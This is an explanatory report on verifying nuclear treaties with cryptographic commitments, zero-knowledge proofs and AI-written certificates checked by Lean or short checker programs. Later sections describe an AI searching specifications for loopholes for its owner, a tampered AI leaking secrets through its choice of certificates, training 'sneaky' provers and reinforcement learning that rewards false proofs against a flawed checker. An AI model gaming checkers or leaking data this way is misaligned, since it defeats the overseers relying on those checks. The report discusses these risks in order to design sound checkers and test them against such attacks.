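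The order of the visits affects how much inspectors learn from them. Philippe and colleagues say that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. Starting with those sites would suit a negotiation in which each side makes small concessions in turn, but it would also let a cheating host leave the false entries until last. Ten successful visits in an order chosen by the host would therefore be weak evidence that the eleventh entry is true.

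They also want to test whether the declaration leaves any sites out. If American intelligence suspects an undeclared site, the United States gives its coordinates and North Korea opens the leaf for that point. If the leaf shows a site, both sides wait for the scheduled visit. If it marks the point as empty, a special inspection follows. Empty points need leaves because a tree containing only the declared sites would give North Korea no simple way to prove that it had left a place out, and North Korea could try to add the site after being asked about it.

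The test works only for places that somebody already suspects and asks about. The coordinates in each question would also reveal to North Korea what American satellites or agents have noticed. North Korea would want a limit on the number of questions, since enough of them would reveal the whole map. The proposal eases the conflict over timing, but the American side would still be accepting a number whose usefulness depends on inspections that North Korea could later refuse.

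For longer agreements, Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign a new commitment at regular intervals and include in each one a hash of the previous signed commitment. Changing an old declaration would then break every later link in the chain, and the state could not deny having made the original declaration.

### Lost keys and ageing hashes

An honest state that loses its random numbers cannot open its own entries, and inspectors cannot distinguish it from a cheating state that claims to have lost them. Backups reduce this risk but give spies more copies to steal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) simplifies storage by deriving every random number from one long-term secret key. The design is part of a "warhead passport" system, which records the events in each warhead's life as a chain of commitments. A single key is easier to guard than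 thousands of random numbers, but a thief who got it could test guesses about every entry the state had sealed. The Council's argument about unlimited computing power also no longer applies, because every random number comes from that key.

A hash function can also turn out to be weaker than experts believed. In 2005 the Council wrote that experts had found no deficiency in SHA-1, the 160-bit function it used as its example, and Garwin had recommended the same function. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. This does not automatically undo old declarations, because a state that wanted to change an honestly sealed entry would need a second message that matched the existing hash. Finding one is much harder than preparing two matching messages in advance. The danger is that a state already knew a secret way to find collisions when it made its commitment.

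If doubts arise about a hash function, Philippe and colleagues would have states commit to the same data again with a new one. States would have to do this before anyone could find collisions in the old function, since a state that could find them might change its entries during the switch. New commitments restore binding but not hiding, because the rival still has the old hashes. This is a further reason to make the random numbers long from the beginning.

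### Whose hash function?

Each government may suspect that the other's cryptographic standard contains a hidden weakness, so Perry and Zhukov use both. They hash every item with SHA-256 and with a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, and join the two results end to end, which cryptographers call a *combiner*. To cheat, a state would need a single pair of messages that collided under both functions, so binding holds as long as either function is sound. In 2005 the Council had suggested joining two or three hashes to guard against future discoveries, and a treaty that included China could add a Chinese standard in the same way.

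The combined hash is twice as long, so opening one of 1,024 sites takes 640 bytes instead of 320. Mixing the two hashes into one of the original length would save space but lose the guarantee, because differences in one could cancel differences in the other. *Robust multi property combiners for hash functions revisited* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak, 2008) describes a combiner that also preserves several other properties. Its output is twice as long too, which matches the known minimum for general constructions that protect against collisions.

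Joining hashes end to end gives the inspected state less protection. If the Russian function leaked part of its input, the Russian half of an American commitment would leak it, however good SHA-256 was. Experts would probably have noticed a crude leak in a public standard, and adding long random numbers to the input helps protect the declaration. Fischlin and colleagues show how to make a combiner that stays hard to invert if either function is, but it accepts only inputs of a fixed length. A treaty form with fixed-length fields could meet that requirement. But a function that is hard to invert can still reveal a few characters of its input.

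Using two functions requires a lot of computation when a state wants to prove something about an entry without opening it. The state can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. The proof has to reproduce each hash calculation as many arithmetic conditions. Perry and Zhukov estimate that proving one entry belongs to a tree takes about 826,000 conditions with SHA-256, and the Russian function adds more. Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, needs about 4,050. Switching to it would make the proofs much faster, but both governments would have to accept a newer function in place of the standards they chose.

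## Turning treaty obligations into conditions a program can test

Perry and Zhukov need the hashing because their proofs show that a sealed entry obeys the treaty's rules. Before a state can prove this, both sides have to write the rules as conditions a program can test. The checker uses these conditions, called the *specification*, in place of the treaty's text. If the two differ, the checker will pass conduct the treaty forbids or reject conduct it allows.

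Getting from a treaty's text to a specification takes five steps:

1. Fix the meaning of each term.
2. List the places and statuses an item may have, and the permitted changes between them.
3. Write each rule as a condition on the records.
4. Run the conditions on past and invented cases.
5. Agree who may amend them.

The warhead passport is a useful case because its designers published their rules, code and timings. It grew out of work at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California. So far it has run only on invented data.

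### Fixing the terms

A treaty that limits warheads has to define when a device counts as one. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), a device starts to count when its producer hands it to the military. In Russia, that is a transfer from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, to the Ministry of Defence. The device stops counting when the military returns it to be taken apart, and a rebuilt warhead counts as a new one. A program can test this definition because every handover has a date and a signature. But finished devices that stay at the factory do not count, so a state could stockpile them there.

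A treaty's wording also affects how much a program can test. New START let a state reject a proposed inspector only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier breach of the inspection rules. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let a state reject any proposed inspector without giving a reason. A program with trusted records could test an objection under New START, but it would have nothing to test under the European treaty because every objection is valid. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Everything Counts* (2022) expects a future American-Russian treaty to follow New START on this point.

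### What a passport records

Russia's military used to keep a paper passport with each warhead, listing everything that happened to it. The digital version has eleven fields, and each event adds an entry.

| Field | Content | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | When the event happened | It cannot be earlier than the previous entry. |
| Location | A storage site, base or transfer point | It must be on the agreed list. |
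| Status | For example active, reserve or dismantled | It must be on the agreed list. |
| Secondary component | Identifier of the warhead's second stage | Every entry must include component data. |
| Two limited-life components | Identifiers of the tritium bottle and the battery | In Russia, a replacement must change at least one of them. |
| Operation | For example a safety check or a rail shipment | In Russia, a rail shipment must follow a handover to a rail crew. |
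| Personnel | Who was responsible | An American handover must name two different people. |
| Exception, and reason | A flag and an explanation | A flagged entry must give a reason. |
| Previous hash | The commitment to the entry before | It links the entries into a chain. |

Russia and the United States have separate rules because they handle warheads differently. Russia moves them by road and rail, while the United States also uses aircraft and ships. A Russian warhead can have one of eight statuses, and an American warhead one of six. Some rules limit where an operation can happen. For example, a Russian warhead can have depot-level maintenance only at a central storage site. Other rules set minimum and maximum journey times between two sites, which leaves little time for an undeclared stop.

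All of these rules test whether a warhead's history is orderly, but none counts warheads, so a treaty ceiling would need a separate test. The designers' accounts differ on whether the system reveals the total. Brown (2023) reports in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* that the first exchange of data would show how many warheads each side has. Perry and Zhukov write that the commitments hide the number too, but their setup phase includes a commitment to each initial warhead record, and a rival could count those commitments.

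### From rules to 23 million constraints

The proof system works only with arithmetic, so a compiler translates every rule into *constraints*, which are simple equations between numbers. Under one of the Russian rules, a rail journey from Trekhgorny, in the Urals, to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, in the Far East, must take 72 to 80 hours. If the journey takes t hours, one way to write this rule is to require that t − 72 and 80 − t each fit into four binary digits. Each digit b must satisfy b·(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

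Four binary digits can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 15. So t − 72 fits only if t is between 72 and 87, and 80 − t fits only if t is between 65 and 80. Both fit only if t is between 72 and 80. A journey of 76 hours gives 4 and 4, both 0100 in binary. A journey of 100 hours gives 28 and −20, so neither fits.

This rule needs about ten constraints. The full set, which cryptographers call a circuit, has 23,254,511 constraints for Russia and 23,266,813 for the United States. The two countries' rules differ a good deal, but the totals differ by only about 12,000, so nearly all the constraints must come from something the circuits share, almost certainly the hashing.

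### Proving that a sealed entry obeys the rules

With each new commitment, the state sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden entry and the one before it satisfy every constraint. Perry and Zhukov use Groth16, a proof system that combines all the constraints into one equation between polynomials. If any constraint fails, the two sides are different polynomials, and a test at one random point will almost certainly reveal the difference, as it did with the straight lines in the x·y example.

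Groth16 needs no exchange of messages. A setup phase picks a secret point and publishes values that let the prover calculate with the point without learning it. The prover also mixes fresh random numbers into each proof so that the proof reveals nothing about the entry.

On a rented server with 64 GB of memory, preparation took about four and a half minutes and making the proof took about 33 more. Checking the proof, which is 384 bytes long, took about 23 milliseconds, so the inspected state does nearly all the computing. The designers of Russia's warhead database expected about one transaction a minute, which would require about 37 such servers running all the time. At 10,000 entries a day, the volume that Perry and Zhukov assume when they estimate storage, the state would need about 260. The other side could check all 10,000 proofs on one machine in under four minutes.

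The setup has to be trustworthy because anyone who knows the secret point can forge proofs. A forger can construct polynomials that agree at that point and nowhere else, and the checker will accept them. Usually, several parties each contribute a secret number as a precaution, so that nobody can reconstruct the point unless all of them pool their numbers. This suits two rivals because each can destroy its own number without having to trust the other. A third state relying on the proofs would still have to consider whether the two had colluded. Perry and Zhukov include a setup phase in their protocol but do not describe a joint procedure like this.

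### Asking to see part of an entry

A valid proof shows that the hidden record obeys the rules, but the record may still be false. The passport system therefore lets each side challenge the other at agreed intervals. Suppose Russia picks an American commitment and asks for the location, operation and previous hash. The United States reveals those three fields and their sibling hashes. Russia might learn that the warhead underwent maintenance at Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas, and identify an earlier commitment for the same warhead.

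The challenger can compare the answer with its own intelligence, even old intelligence, without revealing what it knows. William Moon, who led the technical team, compared this with the game Battleship, in which each answer helps a player choose the next question. The team wrote 50 sample challenges for its demonstration to American officials in December 2022.

The timing of the commitments could also reveal information. Perry and Zhukov want a state to send each one as soon as the event happens. A rival who saw a burst of commitments and a convoy leaving a base on the same day could guess that they were connected. Brown reports that Moon, at the demonstration, expected a delay of 30 to 90 days, which would make such guesses harder but would also mean that rivals learned of violations later.

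### Testing the rules before signing

The demonstration ran several dozen rules on 50 invented passports. A good set of test cases also includes histories that should fail, and trying a few reveals gaps in the published rules. Perry and Zhukov reason that a warhead's location must stay the same if no transport took place, but neither of their two lists of rules includes this condition. As written, the Russian rules would accept a safety check at Bryansk followed an hour later by an inventory at Irkutsk, thousands of kilometres away, with no journey in between. The software may contain the missing test, but governments would have to make sure that the code matched the agreed list.

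Another Russian rule requires certain checks to appear at least once in the data. The proof covers only an entry and its predecessor, so it cannot show that they do. The specification would also have to prevent two entries from following the same predecessor, because otherwise one warhead's history could branch into two.

The rules also need to be tested on honest records. Perry and Zhukov based the Russian rules on published descriptions and on conversations with retired American officials who had helped upgrade Russia's database. Real operations may break the rules more often than Perry and Zhukov expect. Each state could privately run a draft specification on its own past records and report how many honest entries failed, although it might exaggerate the number to get looser rules.

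Using AI to write the specification makes these tests more important. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four short legal statements into code. For "Every man is obliged to run", its program labelled any name it received as a man without checking. A program for another statement returned the opposite of the right answer, even though a comment in the code stated the right one. Twice, both the model and the human author reviewed wrong code and missed the error. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but four statements are too few to estimate an error rate for any model, and a treaty would have hundreds of conditions.

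### When a blizzard breaks a rule

Perry and Zhukov give an example in which an honest state cannot prove compliance. Russia loads a warhead onto a train at Trekhgorny bound for Komsomolsk-na-Amure. A blizzard buries the tracks and delays the train by 24 hours. The journey then exceeds the 80-hour limit, so no valid proof exists for the arrival entry. Instead, Russia sets the exception flag, writes an explanation and opens both fields to the United States. It also sends a different proof, which shows only that it is claiming an exception.

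The program cannot judge the explanation. American officials can accept it, perhaps after looking at weather records, or refer it to a bilateral commission set up by the treaty. New START had such a commission, and Brown reports that Moon thought the passport system needed one too.

The exception clause is needed for completeness, but a state could use it to hide cheating. A state that wanted an extra day to unload a warhead somewhere could wait for bad weather. The clause would be safer if a blizzard excused only the late arrival and the proof still covered all the other rules. The treaty could also specify how many exceptions in a year would trigger an inspection.

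### Would the databases behind it be accurate?

The passports would take their data from the databases the two militaries already use, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. Perry and Zhukov expect both to be accurate because a military that loses track of its own warheads risks theft or unauthorised use, and because foreign satellites or intercepted signals could expose a false record.

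Moon, who worked on AICMS for the Pentagon, describes it in an article for the Stimson Center. Russian staff write down each action by hand and later enter it at a secure terminal, where software logs every keystroke. The system cut the time for a full audit from two or three weeks to a couple of hours. This supports the view that Russia knows where its warheads are, although copying from paper leaves room for honest mistakes. American knowledge of the system is old and incomplete, because the cooperation ended in 2013 and the Americans never got inside the Moscow command centre after helping to build it. AICMS covers only warheads in storage, so a treaty on all warheads would need another source of data for those on missiles.

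A more serious problem is that an accurate database does not guarantee an honest declaration. A cheating state could keep complete records for itself and leave 50 warheads out of the data it uses for the passports, without inventing any false histories. The designers reply that the hidden warheads would need the same crews, trucks and bunkers as the declared ones, so the state would have to keep the two sets of movements from clashing. Still, a military that plans every movement in advance could probably manage this for a small number of warheads.

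Foreign surveillance is also weaker evidence than Perry and Zhukov suggest, because Pomper and colleagues write that satellites cannot identify and track something as small and mobile as a warhead. Pomper and colleagues would put sensors on the trucks, railcars and cranes that handle warheads and compare the readings with the passports. This would give inspectors a second source of evidence, but both sides would have to trust more equipment.

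### A test ban without a number

Most of the passport's rules are easy to formalise because a military already records the relevant facts. The central promise of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, is harder to formalise. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion or specify a yield, the amount of energy released.

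People often call this a "zero yield" ban, but a program could not test compliance by checking whether the yield was zero, because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and even a lump of plutonium on a shelf releases a little nuclear energy. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, one fission leads to about ten in all, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

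The condition "k stays below 1" is precise enough for a specification, but the treaty doesn't state it, so a program that tested for it would be applying the American interpretation. American officials have accused Russia of experiments that break this standard, which Russia denies. Even if everyone accepted the definition, seismic stations cannot detect such small releases of energy, and proving compliance would require measurements from inside the experiment, which could reveal weapon designs. The states would have to agree on the definition and on access to those measurements before a checker could help.

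### A threshold that loses its meaning

Negotiators often replace something they care about with something easier to measure. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe has a "two-metre rule", which lets a host keep inspectors out of places with no entrance more than two metres wide. A tank cannot fit through such an entrance, so the substitute works as long as tanks stay about the same size.

Limits on AI training use a less stable substitute, the amount of computation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run needs no declaration.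 If better methods later halve the computation needed for the same capability, an identical run will produce a model that would once have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The checker will still correctly report that the run is below the threshold, but the threshold will miss models it was meant to cover.

Daley points out that developers can also add capabilities without a new training run, by having a finished model do more computation when it answers. They could also split training across companies or countries, so the specification has to say when several runs count as one. He still thinks the threshold is defensible for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that others can observe before the model is finished. He treats the threshold as a warning sign that will need regular revision.

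### Conduct that passes every test

In 2016 somebody found a flaw in TheDAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, and withdrew about a third of its money. The code permitted every step, and *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains that anyone who holds that the code is the law has to regard such a flaw as a feature. Most of Ethereum's users eventually agreed to rewrite the ledger and reverse the withdrawals, but two rival states would have no majority to appeal to if they found a similar flaw in a program that checks a treaty.

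A capable AI could search for similar flaws in a treaty specification by proposing millions of sequences of events, keeping those that satisfy every rule and picking the ones that help its owner most. Pomper and colleagues describe one such scheme, in which an undeclared warhead travels everywhere with a declared one. Their histories are practically identical, so the declared warhead's valid passport also provides cover for the hidden one. Using detectors to count the warheads in each truck would expose this, unless a detector mistook two warheads for one.

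Pomper and colleagues estimate that if each secret transfer has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one exceeds half after 14 transfers, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 51%. This assumes that every transfer has the same chance of detection, independent of the others. An AI that had found a blind spot could use it repeatedly, and 14 transfers might be no riskier than one. Pomper and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated models could improve a cheater's odds, and they propose that the other side use similar models to look for unusual patterns. They also recommend rechecking old data whenever an inspector catches a violation, to see whether the same method worked before.

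The states could also run this search on a draft before signing it. A search that found no flaws would not prove that there were none, and each state would be tempted to keep quiet about flaws that favoured it. Independent teams would help. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what the testers may assume about a cheat, disclosing who pays them and having others repeat the tests. For the most sensitive work, he suggests a jointly trusted panel that publishes its conclusions but protects its methods.

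A treaty can also include a duty that nobody tries to formalise. Article VIII of New START required a party that thought its actions might look ambiguous to take measures to protect the treaty's effectiveness. With a clause like this, an inspecting state could complain about conduct that passed every test, and the commission would then have to judge the purpose of that conduct.

### Who may change the rules

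Governments have some experience writing law as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law in a language called Catala. In New South Wales, a government department translated a 2020 gaming regulation into code, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool.

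These projects show that officials can code detailed administrative rules, which is encouraging for passport entries and notifications. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (2018) warns that rules lose some generality when they are coded. Programmers also have to choose between possible readings of a rule, and *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) argues that the organisations using the code should take responsibility for these choices. A domestic court can correct a bad choice, but treaty partners rarely have a court that both accept. Their governments would therefore have to approve each choice and state whether the code or the treaty text prevails if the two conflict.

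The technical design affects how easy it is to correct the rules later. Groth16 needs a new setup whenever the circuit changes, so fixing even one rule would mean repeating the joint setup procedure. Designers can avoid some of this repetition by keeping lists of sites and travel times outside the circuit, as data that the commission can update. They would also have to keep the old versions, because an entry from 2030 should be checked against the rules that applied in 2030.

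If every amendment to the specification needs both governments' consent, neither can change the rules to trap the other. But a state that benefits from a flaw can block its repair. An expiry date on the specification would pressure both to renegotiate, though if they failed, the checker would have no agreed rules to apply.

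## Getting a capable AI to produce certificates

Once both governments have approved a specification, each can run its own AI to produce certificates for it, and the other side only has to trust the checker. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness so that it holds against every possible prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and has read the checker's code. That covers a rival's secret model, and even a model that somebody has tampered with.

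### Each state runs its own generator

The inspected state can run its AI inside a military network to prove compliance from its own secret records. The inspecting state receives only the commitments and the certificates, and never needs access to the AI or the records. It still needs to visit some bunkers to test the records.

The inspecting state can use its AI to prove a violation from evidence it has collected, such as satellite pictures, old intelligence and the entries the other side has opened. If a passport entry places a warhead at one base while a picture shows it at another, those two items are the certificate. The accused government doesn't have to trust the AI that found the conflict, though it can still dispute the picture. Even if the picture is too sensitive to publish, the inspecting state can check the certificate privately to avoid making an accusation based on its own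 AI's mistake.

The burden of proof depends on who holds the data. A state that keeps its records secret has to prove compliance by a fixed deadline, and a state that alleges a violation has to prove it. If both fail, the question stays open, and the treaty has to specify what happens next.

If the inspected state's own AI has been tampered with, it could leak secrets through its choice of certificates, since many claims have several valid ones, as the 8 kg claim in the plutonium example did. One choice between two certificates reveals only one bit, but thousands of certificates could reveal a warhead's location. The state can reduce this risk by having a simple program rewrite every certificate in a standard form before it leaves the building.

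### Writing the proof in Lean

The most general way to produce a certificate is to have the AI write a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can state a theorem and prove it, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Here is the 5 kg limit from the plutonium example in Lean:

```
theorem limit (d1 d2 : ℝ) (h1 : d1 ≤ 3) (h2 : d2 ≤ 4)
    (h3 : d1 + 2 * d2 ≤ 7) : d1 + d2 ≤ 5 := by linarith
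```

The first line introduces two real numbers and names two of the constraints. The second adds the third constraint and, after the colon, the claim. Everything after ":=" is the proof, a single command that searches for suitable weights and turns them into steps for the kernel. The two governments have to read the statement, but they can leave checking the proof to the kernel.

Lean can also express claims that no list of weights could prove. For example, an AI could try to prove that in every history the passport rules accept, a warhead stays in one place until a transport entry moves it. The attempt would fail for the published rules because they omit that condition, and the failure might help somebody find the omission.

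### Leaving the certificate to ordinary software

The AI can use other software to help produce the certificate. In the plutonium case, it could read the shipping records and pick out the ones that limit how much material could have moved, and an ordinary linear programming solver could then find the weights. Each constraint would have to cite a record that the checker can look up. Using a solver is more reliable, since a good one will find valid weights whenever they exist.

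Software engineers already divide the work like this in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The verifier checks whether it can prove that a program meets its specification, but it often can't do so without hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. An AI can suggest the hints. The verifier has to prove each hint as well, so a false one can't make it accept a program that doesn't meet its specification.

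DafnyBench tests this by removing the hints from working programs and asking models to restore them. The best success rate in the original study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model in a later test, and about 96% for all the tested models combined. A state that ran several models could expect a similar benefit, since it needs only one accepted certificate. However, Dafny's verifier is a large program, so rivals would want it to output a proof that a smaller program could check.

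### Training a model to convince a checker

A third approach is to train the model on the checker's verdicts. The result, which Amit and colleagues call a *self-proving model*, gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written checker that the answer is correct. They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 105 the answer is 21, and the proof is the pair of numbers −2 and 5, because −2·252 + 5·105 = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The checker also has to confirm that 21 divides both numbers. Otherwise it would accept 42, which equals 252 − 2·105 but does not divide 105.

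Amit and colleagues used two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates proofs that the checker has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own proofs, and training reinforces those the checker accepts. A model that never produces an accepted proof can't learn from the second method, so it needs some transcript learning first.

A very small model trained by imitation to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers was right for 98.8% of pairs, but it proved only 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that a weaker starting model proved from 40% to almost 80%, though this took four million training steps. The best results came from training on the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produced a model that was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.0% of the time.

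Those two figures measure average performance over many number pairs, while soundness applies to every pair. A state that wants to certify an unusual declaration therefore can't count on a 96% chance of success. Training is also unnecessary for this task, since Euclid's method finds a valid proof every time. It makes more sense for problems without such a method, but each of these models learned only one task.

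By Amit and colleagues' own account, developers have since widely adopted the group's reinforcement method, under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

### When the checker is also a neural network

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed training the verifier too. In the paper's game, a powerful prover argues for an answer whether or not it is true, and a weaker verifier learns which arguments to believe. The analysis favours versions in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, expecting the prover to respond with whatever works best against it. A treaty checker is in the same position, because both sides know its code before anyone submits a certificate.

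In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried a version with language models on school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then trained a larger model in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next round's verifier on both kinds of solution.

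The verifiers became harder to fool. Those trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained exploitable until the fourth round. Against those trained with a hundredth, attacks limited to 8,000 training steps failed after the first round. People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the solutions eventually became almost unintelligible.

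Training a model to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The pair scored 56.9%, about the same as the solver alone, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Still, the result supports letting one system find the answer and another write the certificate.

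None of these learned verifiers could serve as a treaty's checker, because they are neural networks that neither side could inspect, and because resisting a limited set of attacks is a much weaker guarantee than soundness. They may be more useful for training an AI to write explanations that human analysts can follow.

### What AI could prove by late 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review. By August it had Lean proofs of ten other results, on problems that had been open for a decade or more. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model wrote the Lean versions. According to Quartz (2026), they contain no "sorry", the word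 that marks a missing step in Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. An independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has asked companies to supply formal proofs where possible. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group's advice was not an endorsement of the results.

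It is hard to tell from these releases how often the AI fails, which a treaty designer would need to know. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, but the ratio of those numbers isn't a success rate. One problem can lead to several manuscripts, and the company published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

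Proofs about software are closer to treaty work because they involve long lists of rules and cases, and because inspectors' instruments run on software. The slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by the language's chief architect, describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated system proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real software projects, with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

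*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which AI agents work on proofs for xv6, a small operating system. The proof files contain 1.6 million lines of Rocq, an older language similar to Lean. For comparison, CompCert, a landmark verified compiler, took 42,000 lines and about three years of one person's work, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI proofs may simply be wordy, so their length isn't evidence of quality. But if Rocq accepts them as a proof of the main theorem, nobody has to read most of the lines.

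The agents could run Rocq after every change and repair whatever it rejected, which probably matters a great deal. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave two leading models of the time an example from seL4, another verified operating system. Both recognised the project but misused one of its specialised proof commands. A treaty specification would be just as unfamiliar to a model, so a state should let its generator practise with the checker well before the first deadline.

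### When no certificate arrives

Even a good generator will sometimes fail to prove a true claim. Suppose a state makes 1,000 claims a year, of which 990 are true, and its AI fails to prove 2% of the true ones. About 20 true claims will then lack a certificate, along with the 10 false ones. If the treaty counted every missing certificate as a violation, about two out of three findings of violation would be wrong.

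The state can run the checker itself before it submits a certificate, so it will usually know if the certificate fails. It could then try another model or ask its own experts for help. If it still has no valid certificate by the deadline, an inspection of the item is a reasonable consequence. The inspection should be automatic, because a cheating government can always claim that its AI had trouble with the proof.

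### What training against a checker rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the AI to produce whatever the checker accepts. If the checker is sound, only valid proofs earn a reward. But if it has a flaw, such as the missing test for negative weights in the plutonium example, a false proof that exploits it earns the same reward and may be easier to find than a valid one. An honest state could train an AI to produce false proofs without noticing, because its officials would see only that the checker accepted the certificates.

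A dishonest state could do this on purpose, in private and with as many attempts as its resources allowed. If the checker relies on chance, repeated attempts are a danger even when the checker has no flaw. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false claim, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The treaty would have to limit the number of attempts or require a far smaller chance of error. The divisor checker and Lean's kernel don't rely on chance, so repetition alone wouldn't get a false claim past them.

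The states can use the same training to search for flaws in a draft specification by attacking the draft checker. Before signing, each state would train a "sneaky" model to get false claims past the checker, and the two states would repair any flaws the models found.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The zlib theorem is true, but a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem also covers only part of the software. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) describes how a tester used Anthropic's model Claude to run the verified program on unusual inputs. The 105 million runs exposed two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered.

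Contradictory assumptions are a more serious problem for treaty claims. Suppose one record shows that at most 3 kg could be missing from the first plutonium plant, while a faulty scale implies that at least 4 kg is missing. These limits are d1 ≤ 3 and −d1 ≤ −4, which add up to 0 ≤ −1. A generator can add that false inequality five times to the valid limit d1 + d2 ≤ 5 and so "prove" that d1 + d2 ≤ 0, meaning that nothing is missing. The checker accepts this proof because every weight is positive and every sum is correct. Lean would accept it too, because anything follows from a contradiction.

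The remedy is to require a second certificate, a set of values that satisfies all the assumptions at once. The values d1 = 3 and d2 = 2 satisfy the original three constraints. No values satisfy all the constraints once the faulty scale reading is included, so the checker would reject the claim and the two governments would have to find out which record was wrong.

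## Building a checker that both sides can inspect

Once the data have been read in, a checker for the plutonium limit takes nine lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
def accept(rows, limits, goal, bound, w, q):
    if q < 1 or len(w) != len(rows):
        return False
    if any(x < 0 for x in w):
        return False
    for j in range(len(goal)):
        if sum(x * row[j] for x, row in zip(w, rows)) != q * goal[j]:
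            return False
    return sum(x * m for x, m in zip(w, limits)) <= q * bound
```

The agreed records supply the left sides of the constraints (`rows`), their right sides (`limits`, here 3, 4 and 7) and the total to be bounded (`goal`). The generator supplies the claimed `bound` and the weights `w`, written as whole numbers over a common denominator `q`. For the 5 kg limit, the weights ½, 0 and ½ become 1, 0 and 1 with `q` = 2. Testing that the constraints don't contradict one another would take a few more lines of code.

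If the checker did not require q to be at least 1, a generator could set q and all the weights to 0. The checker would then only compare 0 with 0, so it would accept any bound, even 0 kg. A careful reader can spot this flaw in nine lines of code but could easily overlook it in 50,000, which is the main reason to keep the code short.

### Requirements besides short code

The checker has to give the same answer on every run and every machine, or the two governments will argue about whose computer was right. Whole numbers help because computers round ordinary decimals, and a rounding error could push a false claim under the bound. Lean's proof-checking kernel failed this requirement until September. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and the result of a new comparison could depend on which ones came before it. This made it possible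 to prove "False", a statement from which everything else follows, with a crafted input.

If the checker can't decide, it has to reject. One routine in Lean's kernel returned "no" when it could not classify an expression. Although that default looks cautious, it switched off a later safeguard and let a false proof through.

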